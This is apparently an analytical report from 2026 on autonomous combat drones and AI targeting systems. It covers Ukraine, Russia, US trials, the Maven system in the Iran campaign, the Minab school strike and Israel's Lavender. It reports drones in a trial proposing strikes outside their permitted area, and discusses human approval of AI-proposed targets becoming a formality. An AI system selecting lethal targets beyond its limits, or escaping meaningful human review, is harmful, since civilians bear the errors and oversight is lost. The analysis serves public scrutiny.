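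The study is too small to support the researchers' claim that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Only six pilots took part in the busier condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results do support the narrower claim that the number of drones matters less when each one rarely needs help. Wing's drones can handle many unexpected events by themselves, and the pilot can pause the whole operation if the weather turns bad. Pausing a delivery usually does little harm, but armed drones may be under attack or about to lose their targets.

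A sudden change in the number of drones can itself strain an operator. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy changed little when the next clip had two more or two fewer drones, but it fell when the number jumped by eight or more. Combat would produce such jumps as drones are destroyed and reinforcements arrive. However, Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, so operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. They also say that there is no universal limit on how many drones an operator can handle, because it depends on the task, the display and the behaviour of the swarm.

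### More people and group orders

These studies suggest that a shortage of operators is a good reason to automate flying but a much weaker reason to automate the choice of targets. An army can keep people in charge of that choice by adding reviewers, giving orders to groups of drones, or both.

Adding reviewers means deciding how they should share the work. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, NASA researchers Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023) describe systems in which several operators manage a common pool of drones, and write that many questions about how the operators would interact remain unanswered. If the drones were armed, two reviewers might each assume that the other had checked a target. Assigning each target to one named reviewer would prevent this, but some reviewers could then have a long queue while others had nothing to do.

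Group orders save more time. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising complex systems, proposes that people stop piloting continuously and instead set the mission and its limits, handle exceptions and give authorisation. For example, a reviewer might spend three minutes deciding whether drones may attack a group of 50 vehicles. Ten such decisions would cover 500 targets and take 30 minutes of work, which four people could finish within ten minutes.

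The reviewer would spend six times as long on each decision but less than four seconds per vehicle. That may be enough when reconnaissance has identified the group as a tank battalion in open country, but not when the group is a line of traffic that includes some military trucks, because a decision that is right for most of the vehicles could be wrong for the rest. Group orders therefore work best where the targets are alike and civilians are far away, which are also the conditions where autonomous weapons are easiest to justify.

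Replacing reviewers with software makes each drone more expensive. Bronk and Watling complain that writers often describe a quadcopter costing about $2,500 and then credit it with abilities that are unlikely to be available for less than about $80,000. At those prices, one capable drone would cost an army as much as 32 simple ones. The 2024 estimate includes better batteries, sensors and radios as well as computing power, so recognising targets alone should cost less. OFFSET's vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 and could navigate by themselves, but they only had to recognise printed tags.

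An army that is short of operators needs software to choose targets only when decisions come faster than the available people can make them and orders to whole groups of drones would be too crude. Otherwise, the army has to decide whether the lives at stake justify the cost of more reviewers.

### Jammed and delayed links

Adding human reviewers doesn't help if jamming cuts them off from the drones. Large numbers can make this loss of contact more likely, since many drones may have to share the same frequencies and relays.

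A drone that loses its link does not always have to choose its own target. A drone flying to a building only needs to navigate. If a pilot has already selected a tank, software can follow it for the last part of the flight. Drones can also keep working together without a person. *GURU* describes trials in CODE, another DARPA programme, in which one commander supervised several aircraft, including when communications and satellite navigation were unavailable. These tasks require autonomous flight, and following the tank also requires target tracking, but a person has still chosen the target.

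Delayed communication links also affect flying a drone more than choosing its target. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied delays between a swarm and its operator experimentally in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Even with a single drone, a pilot with a two-second delay who is following a truck at 50 kilometres an hour would be steering toward a point about 28 metres behind it. A decision that the truck is a lawful target will usually still be right two seconds later, so a person can still make that decision over a slow link if the drone can steer itself.

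Many Ukrainian units avoid jamming by controlling their drones through fibre-optic cables. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Russian forces had also increased their use of cable-guided Molniya drones in several parts of the front by 19 November, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

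Ukraine's National Guard has greatly increased its use of drones with cables, which keep a pilot in control. This is good evidence that jamming does not force an army to adopt autonomy, because the Guard faces a sophisticated enemy and has strong reasons to use whatever works. However, the figure covers only one part of Ukraine's forces, and drones that choose their own targets could still become more common alongside those with cables.

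Cables do not ease the shortage of operators, because each drone still needs a pilot. They also limit range. The usual maximum has been about 20 kilometres, but Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia. Drones may not be able to fly that far regularly in combat, because a longer cable is heavier and more likely to break.

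Relays can extend a radio link. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes the growing use of uncrewed "motherships", larger drones that carry small ones towards their targets. A mothership can also relay their signals, although losing it may cut off several drones at once. Gosselin-Malo describes jamming as a cat-and-mouse game in which operators exploit momentary vulnerabilities. A drone that can wait for a gap in the jamming may be able to send its pilot a picture and receive a decision, even if the link fails for most of the flight.

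These methods do not cover every case. An army might want to attack a mobile missile launcher 300 kilometres away without knowing exactly where it is, and expect jamming throughout the search. No cable reaches that far, and nobody can select the launcher before the drone takes off. If no relay or gap in the jamming lets a picture through, the army has to let the drone choose the target or give up the attack. In the opinion article *Russia-Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. That worry is most convincing for targets like this launcher, which move and are beyond reliable communications.

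### Too little time to decide

A person with a good link and only one target may still have too little time to examine the target. Suppose a defender detects a drone two kilometres away. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone will arrive in 40 seconds, which leaves time for a 30-second decision and ten seconds to shoot it down. At 540 kilometres an hour, it will arrive in about 13 seconds, less time than the decision alone takes.

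Ten reviewers could each examine one of ten slow drones, but more reviewers would not help against even one drone that arrives too fast for a single decision. Two people cannot finish a 30-second decision in 15 seconds by splitting it. If nothing can shorten the decision or give earlier warning, software has to decide whether to fire. Lack of time is therefore the clearest reason to let software choose targets, and it explains why warships have had automatic guns for decades.

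The defender can still limit what the software decides. A person can switch on the automatic mode only during an attack and restrict it to fast objects approaching a particular base. Friendly and civilian aircraft may also be in the area, but they are usually far fewer than the civilians on a city street. Better sensors can sometimes allow enough time for a person to make the decision. Detecting the fast drone at eight kilometres instead of two would leave 53 seconds.

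Attackers are seldom in such a hurry, because they choose when to begin. Even if 500 drones have to arrive together to overwhelm a defence, nine people could examine 500 targets in the half-hour before the attack, at 30 seconds each. Approving targets in advance works well for radar sites and parked aircraft. For moving vehicles, an approval given half an hour earlier may no longer be valid, so the drones would need to keep track of the approved vehicles or request approval again.

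A defender has little time to decide what to shoot. If 100 drones arrive within a minute and each decision takes 30 seconds, the defence needs at least 50 people for that minute, though it may need none of them for the rest of the night. A massed attack can therefore push the defender to let machines choose what to shoot, even if people selected all of the attacker's targets.

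## How much do the drones now in use decide for themselves?

People still choose the targets for nearly all drones used in combat today. Software flies many of these drones most of the way and often steers them through the last few hundred metres. Drones that choose their own targets are probably a few percent of the total at most, and perhaps well under one percent.

This estimate is rough because most of the figures come from governments at war or companies that sell drones. Both benefit from making their weapons sound advanced, and governments may also want to hide weapons that break their own rules.

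### Six steps in an attack

News reports often call a drone autonomous when software does only part of the work. For example, Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a Russian security source who said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly autonomously. The source meant that they follow pre-programmed routes. It helps to divide an attack into six steps:

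| Step | What software does in drones now in use | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follows a stored route, sometimes without satellite signals | Set the destination |
| Search | Scans the camera image | Choose the area, and often fly the drone |
| Identification | Marks likely tanks, trucks or guns | Check what the software has marked |
| Choice of target | Selects an object, in a few models and tests | Select the object in nearly all attacks |
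| Final approach | Follows the selected object and steers into it | Little, once the software has locked on |
| Decision to strike | Attacks without asking, in a few models and tests | Authorise the attack |

Navigation is the most automated step. Some Ukrainian drones can navigate without satellites by using terrain and landmarks, according to the defence ministry (ForUA, 2026).

Search and identification are less advanced. In May 2026, *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) described AI in Ukrainian weapons as "still in its infancy" and most helpful for tasks such as picking out a camouflaged tank in a forest for the pilot. AI has since become more common in these weapons. According to InternetUA (2026), the Financial Times reported in September that Ukrainian drones can recognise dozens of categories of military objects, with an operator setting the parameters before launch. Martyshchenko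 (2026), writing for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone who praises software that can mark a target a kilometre away before a person has seen it.

The final approach to the target has changed most. Jamming is often worst close to the target, so a pilot may lose contact in the last seconds of a flight. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot selects an object on the screen and the software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of this software to 2025 on small quadcopters and 2026 on longer-range winged drones. The pilot still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost.

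Choosing a target and deciding to strike it can also be separate steps. In the American trials described below, software proposed targets and a commander accepted or rejected them.

### What Fedorov's 95 percent measures

The best-known figures on drone strikes come from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026. In September he said that drones account for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure includes drones that a pilot flies from start to finish, so it doesn't show how many choose their own targets.

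Fedorov's figures for the damage done by drones have not always measured the same thing. He said that drones destroyed more than 80 percent of enemy targets in 2025 (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*). In June 2026 he said that they caused over 90 percent of enemy losses (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). In an interview a month later, he said that they caused about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The Kyiv Independent (2026) estimates that small drones cause around 80 percent of all battlefield casualties. The claim that drones do most of the damage is therefore well supported, but the 95 percent figure is less certain.

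Fedorov also had a policy to defend. By his own account, he raised the share of the weapons budget that went to drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 percent, over the objections of some generals. He told Kramer that he might join a company developing an AI weapon if he went into business.

The counts of individual strikes are better supported, because the ministry says it confirms them by video. It counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025 and more than 800,000 targets hit in the first half of 2026, including 181,000 in May alone. But the video is not public, and units have a reason to report as many hits as they can. According to *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones*, they earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment.

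The May figure is also hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate of launches. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a March article in Foreign Affairs, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) wrote that about 200,000 remotely controlled drones were being launched in Ukraine each month. If that were still true in May, 181,000 hits would mean that about 90 percent of drones succeeded, which is implausibly high for a front full of jammers. Larger drones that return to base and strike again could explain part of the gap, but it is more likely that launches had increased. Petraeus and Flanagan say Ukraine might build seven million drones in 2026, or about 583,000 a month. If it launched them that fast, the success rate would be 31 percent.

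### Hit rates with and without AI

The most dramatic comparison comes from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who used to advise the Ukrainian government. She wrote that AI guidance raised the success rate of drones from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, which would cut the number a pilot needs for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two.

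If these figures are right, terminal guidance lets the same number of pilots achieve 3.5 to eight times as many hits, while a person still selects every target. Much of the military benefit of AI in Ukraine would then come without reducing human choice.

However, this was not a controlled experiment. Experienced crews may have received the new software first, and they might have done better with any drone. Crews may also have used the software mainly against targets it could recognise easily. A fair test would compare similar crews attacking similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the software.

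Other published hit rates don't isolate the effect of AI. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones. This is a best case from an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, and the article gives no rate for interceptors without AI. RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that 10 to 12 percent of Ukraine's long-range drones hit their targets, compared with 3 to 5 percent of Russia's Shaheds. Air defences, routes or the drones themselves could explain the difference as much as software could.

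### Attacks without an operator's choice

Reports of drones choosing their own human targets predate the use of terminal guidance in Ukraine. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones' software had chosen anyone who was killed.

The first detailed claim from Ukraine concerns a test in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to an area near the front with instructions to attack whatever they found. Nobody could see what the drones saw or call them back. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the test.

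The drones Kokhanovskyy describes fit the definition of an autonomous weapon exactly, but the evidence is weak. UNITED24 Media points out that his word is the only evidence, and he sells drones. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine officially has no such weapons in service.

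There is much more physical evidence for the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In the wreckage of this drone and others like it, Ukrainian experts found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator (Meduza, 2026, summarising the New York Times investigation). They also found small Nvidia computers with stored images of the terrain and code that the experts say listed the types of target to attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

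The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have been flying it, but a Shahed also reaches fixed coordinates without a pilot. The terrain images are evidence of automatic navigation. Only the code supports the claim that the drone chose a target, and only Ukrainian officials and experts are known to have examined the code. Reporters photographed computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Bondar said in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) that the computer was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

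Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the drone had less choice than "fully autonomous" suggests. People programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out something like a propane tank. The Pentagon might call such a weapon semi-autonomous, because a person selected the specific group of targets it could attack. The drone also never reached its target. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. The deaths therefore resulted from a human decision to attack a petrol station and from poor automatic steering, not from software mistaking a person for a target.

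Ukraine has run similar tests. Fedorov told Kramer in July that a drone that has no radio link and chooses its own targets had taken part in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. This is fairly good evidence, because a former minister would know, and the admission is awkward for a government whose rules require a person to verify targets. It also suggests that those rules either allow exceptions for tests or are not always followed.

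The Hornet, an American-made loitering munition, accounts for more of the drones in use. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, grew out of a venture founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A defence source told Rozouvan in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets in Russia over the previous three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select a truck or armoured vehicle by itself, even without a connection to the pilot.

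If Hornets do this, they are autonomous weapons in use on a large scale. But Barros describes only what the drone can do, and Rozouvan's unnamed source does not say how often it does so. "AI targeting" could also mean that a pilot selected a truck and the software followed it. The same uncertainty applies to the Bumblebee, a smaller drone from the same company. LB.ua (2026) reports that the Bumblebee can recognise and lock on to a target with or without a pilot.

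These claims show how quickly the situation has changed. In March 2025, Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described both sides as adding limited machine learning to their drones as a step towards fully AI-powered ones.

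### Swarms in tests and in combat

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only uncrewed vehicles and drones. Petraeus and Flanagan explain that pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. The machines did not communicate with each other, so they did not form a swarm.

Auterion, a drone software company, demonstrated something closer to a swarm on a Maryland farm in 2026. Bloomberg's account, which InternetUA (2026) republished in Ukrainian, describes an operator launching five small quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, towards a tank. The operator marked five spots on the tank using the picture from the lead drone, then pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another.

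Software handled the formation and the final approach, but a person chose the tank and the part of it that each drone would hit. One operator did the work of five pilots and still made every decision about what to attack, although only one obvious target was in view.

The Auterion drones coordinated with each other but did not choose targets. A Swedish test automated that choice. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a drone selected a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. It did not need to coordinate with other drones. If the map limited where the drone could attack, the person who drew it had some control over the result. How much control would depend on what else was in the area, and a test range contains little that is unexpected.

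The Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition tests drones on both coordination and target selection. In January, Auterion's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in Florida with real explosives. At a harder trial in June, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and the commanders refused. A Pentagon official thought the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it learned to find white Toyota pickups in a desert.

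The official described the commanders as "over the loop", because software finds the target and carries out the attack but a person confirms the choice. In the terms used here they were in the loop, since each attack needed their approval. In June this prevented a mistake, as the drones might otherwise have attacked the wrong vehicles in the wrong place. The error shows that limiting the area at launch protects civilians only if the software obeys the limit. The official did not say how many drones made the error or how many targets they identified correctly, so we cannot calculate an error rate.

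Swarms are still rare in combat. According to Resilience Media, analysts told the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine was the first country known to use them routinely, with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Auterion's drones in Ukraine attack one at a time.

### What the United States has bought

Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025, with a planned budget of about $1 billion over two years, but Petraeus and Flanagan write that it delivered only hundreds. At 200,000 launches a month, 1,000 drones would last less than four hours in the war in Ukraine, although many of Replicator's were larger and more capable than a quadcopter.

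The programme's weapons also decide less for themselves than their name suggests. One of the programme's first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator watches through its camera, selects the target and can call off the attack.

The Pentagon's next effort, the Drone Dominance Program, puts more emphasis on quantity. Shephard's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* describes it as a way to buy cheap, lethal drones faster. In December 2025, the Pentagon announced plans to spend about $1 billion in four rounds, ordering 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last. Petraeus and Flanagan say the Pentagon now plans to field more than 300,000 in total.

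At these prices, most of the drones will probably be simple ones flown by a pilot. The $54 billion request for autonomous warfare is far larger, but it is weak evidence of what the weapons can do. Congress may not approve all of it, and the money could pay for better navigation or coordination rather than software that chooses targets.

### What China has documented and displayed

China has an advantage in building drones in large numbers because its factories make most of the world's consumer drones. Petraeus and Flanagan write that China is also investing heavily in "intelligentized warfare", which uses AI throughout command, targeting and the coordination of forces. The Chinese military has also published doctrine on how to attack an enemy's AI, for example by corrupting its data.

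The evidence for actual weapons comes mostly from displays. In 2020 a state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, released video of a truck launching small attack drones from a block of 48 tubes. In December 2025 the Jiutian, a large drone that is supposed to release swarms of smaller ones, flew for the first time. These displays are good evidence that China can launch many drones from one vehicle or is trying to. We can learn little from them about whether the drones can find targets under jamming, and nothing about who would choose those targets in a war.

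Investigators could take apart Russian drones because Russia had fired them at Ukrainian cities. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outside investigators have no comparable wreckage to examine. We should therefore be much less confident about how autonomous China's drones are than about those used in Ukraine. China may have autonomous weapons in service that it has never shown, or it may have shown swarms that would not work in combat.

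### How much of the mass chooses its targets?

In March 2026 Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, and Flanagan estimated that thousands of drones had AI-assisted targeting, among millions that were remotely controlled. By this they meant drones that can find and strike targets without continuous control by an operator. They do not explain how they reached this estimate. If "thousands" means 5,000, that would be about one in 700 of the 3.5 million drones Ukraine built in 2025.

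The estimate was plausible in March but is now probably too low, since Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in a single summer. According to the Financial Times report, Ukraine says its AI-assisted strikes increased tenfold in 2026. Even if the number of drones also grew tenfold, from 5,000 to 50,000, they would still be less than one percent of a year's output of seven million.

Two other sets of figures give similar results. Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, says drones with its technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps identify the target. He says a human commander always checks the target before an attack. A spokesman for Ukraine's armed forces would not comment. We can compare Meier's numbers with the 1.6 million strikes that Ukraine counted between January 2025 and June 2026, and the number of Hornets with the number of drones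 launched in three months.

| AI-guided drones | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 drones (Petraeus and Flanagan's "thousands") | 3.5 million built in 2025 | 0.1 percent |
| 6,000 autonomous strikes (Auterion) | 1.6 million strikes | 0.4 percent |
| Under 1,000 strikes with target recognition (Auterion) | 1.6 million strikes | Under 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 Hornets | 600,000 to 1.75 million launches | 0.6 to 1.7 percent |

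The periods do not match exactly, and each row leaves out other manufacturers. ForUA reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies work on drones with AI and that soldiers can order 46 such products from a state marketplace. The total share with some AI guidance must therefore be higher than in any single row, and the share with terminal guidance alone could be much higher. But the table also counts many attacks in which a person chose the target. Even if every Hornet had chosen its own target, and all other models combined had done so the same number of times, the share choosing their own targets would be no more than about 3.4 percent.

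One reported plan would have quickly increased the use of AI-guided drones. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays an Atlantic story about an operation that Ukraine stopped preparing in July. At that rate, Ukraine would have launched 30,000 drones a month, about nine times as many as the Hornets. The story relies on two anonymous sources, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed, so the story should count for little in any estimate.

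An army could also increase the share without building new drones. If a drone already recognises tanks for its pilot and can steer itself into one, a software update could let it attack without the pilot's approval. Outsiders might not notice, because video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program selected the target. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

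## When AI proposes targets, does the person approving them still decide?

Even when a person has to approve every target, software called a *targeting support system* may propose or rank the targets. Such a system can supply targets for any weapon, including an old cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates. The approval is a real decision only if the person can learn enough about a proposed target to reject it, and sometimes does reject one.

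### Cheap weapons need more targets

An armed force that can fire 20 cruise missiles a day needs at most 20 targets a day. If it also receives 500 long-range drones a day and its staff can prepare only 50 targets, finding targets becomes the bottleneck. The force can store the spare drones, send ten at each target, or find targets faster. Sending ten makes sense if the defence stops 80 percent of them, because two would get through on average. Demand for targets therefore grows, but more slowly than the number of drones.

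Low prices also make lesser targets worth attacking. Few commanders would fire a $2 million Tomahawk at a $100,000 truck, but a $35,000 drone might be worth using on one. An enemy has far more trucks than headquarters, so the list of worthwhile targets gets much longer as weapons get cheaper.

Quadcopters in Ukraine create less of this demand because the pilot usually finds the target during the flight. It comes mainly from weapons that need coordinates before launch.

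Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, an AI system produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked half of them. Kochavi was praising the system, and his figures do not show how many of the targets were correct.

The Pentagon wants similar speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around current AI.

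### From sensor data to an approved strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does now. Together with the account of military AI models in Grossman and Goldman's *From Data to Victory* (2026), this gives roughly the following sequence:

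1. Radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications supply data.
2. Models label what the data contain. For example, a model may take an image and score how likely it is to show a truck, a tank or neither. The system acts on scores above a chosen threshold.
3. Software combines the results into one map of the battlefield.
4. The system lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
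5. It suggests which unit should attack, with which weapon and from which direction.
6. A person approves the strike, sometimes by clicking on the same screen.

After the attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Some important choices are made before the reviewer sees anything. Somebody sets the threshold in the second step, and lowering it finds more hidden launchers but also lets in more false matches. Somebody also decides what counts as important in the fourth step. The reviewer can reject a bad proposal but cannot restore a better one that the software left out.

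AI labelling can be quite inaccurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for AI, and they measure how well objects were recognized in images, so we cannot infer the error rate of approved strikes in 2026 from them.

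### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and moved fast. The U.S. Department of Defense reported about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026) and more than 11,000 in the first 29 (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026). According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days.

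| Period | Targets struck, approximately | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 13 | 6,000 | 462 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 313 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 222 |

In the first 13 days, American forces struck a new target about every three minutes. They used stealth bombers and fighters as well as the cheap LUCAS drone, so cheap drones alone don't explain this pace. If such forces already need hundreds of targets a day, adding tens of thousands of drones would increase the demand for targets.

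The pace does not prove that people reviewed targets hastily. If one officer had spent an hour on each target, reviewing 462 targets a day would have taken 58 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a large military could staff. Analysts had also listed many of the targets before the war. To judge the quality of review, we would need to know how many people did it, how long they took and how many proposals they rejected. The Pentagon has published none of these figures.

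Accounts also differ about what the AI contributed. Anthropic's language model, Claude, had been part of Maven since late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes an even smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents. Maven itself can suggest targets, so the claim that AI picked 1,000 targets could mean anything from software finding unknown launchers to sorting a list that people had made years earlier.

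### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, and there is still no final count. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base.

There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. American investigators reached that conclusion in a preliminary assessment, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a formal investigation followed. An Associated Press (2026) reconstruction supports this conclusion and quotes an unnamed US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school site.

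There is also good evidence about how the mistake happened, though mostly from unnamed officials. The old data that labelled the school as military came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. Officers are supposed to check out-of-date data against newer satellite imagery, but they apparently did not check well enough in the rush of the war's first days. A person familiar with the strike, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target.

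The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them. The people choosing targets never saw the note because their computer systems were not connected to the one that held it.

No published finding establishes that AI selected the school. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say the compound was a *deliberate target*, meaning that analysts had chosen it in advance and kept it on a list that lawyers also reviewed. They say the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. Klare instead describes the school as being on an AI-generated list that nobody had supervised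 adequately, but also calls AI's part in the strike unclear.

Software may have moved the target up the list or shortened the time for checking it without choosing it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that we should worry less about whether AI created the bad data than about AI amplifying such failures. That is a reasonable concern about fast targeting in general, but nobody has published evidence that a slower system would have caught the error at Minab.

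The official investigation could settle some of this. Egypt Independent reports that the general in charge of it submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, has kept it since. In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission thinks the missile hit the building it was aimed at. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's findings, and the administration had still not released its own findings.

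*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) says the mission found an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, though Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that relying on outdated intelligence meant failing to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on whether software proposed the school as a target.

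If Albergotti's sources are right, Minab is a better example of how weak human approval can be than of AI choosing the wrong target. After the earlier legal checks, reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, yet the school stayed on the list. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated record as everyone else will probably make the same mistake, whether a person or a program chose the target.

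### What the critics and the military say

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She was speaking at the commission's hearing in Congress on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. According to Oliverio, she said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a mistake and step in before it did harm. She said AI has cut the time some decisions take in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

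Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worried that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine's output. Klare quotes her remarks to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

The U.S. military says that people stay in charge. In a March briefing, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reports. He said AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Army describes its own practice similarly in a video on Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury* page, about an exercise unrelated to Iran. It says that AI identifies and recommends targets, and that training ensures a soldier makes the final decision.

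Cooper and Mysyshyn could both be right, because Mysyshyn does not deny that a person presses the button. Under the earlier tests of human control, that person must also know enough to refuse and have a real chance to do so. Cooper's promise does not show that either condition is met. A much better reply would be that reviewers had rejected, say, one proposal in ten, with examples of why.

### Lavender, an earlier case

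The commission's record also includes an article about the best-known allegation that approval has become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as probable members of armed groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said the army began to rely on it after checking several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 percent of them correct.

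One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in 206 hours. The officers said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in such roles. This would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not men. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it.

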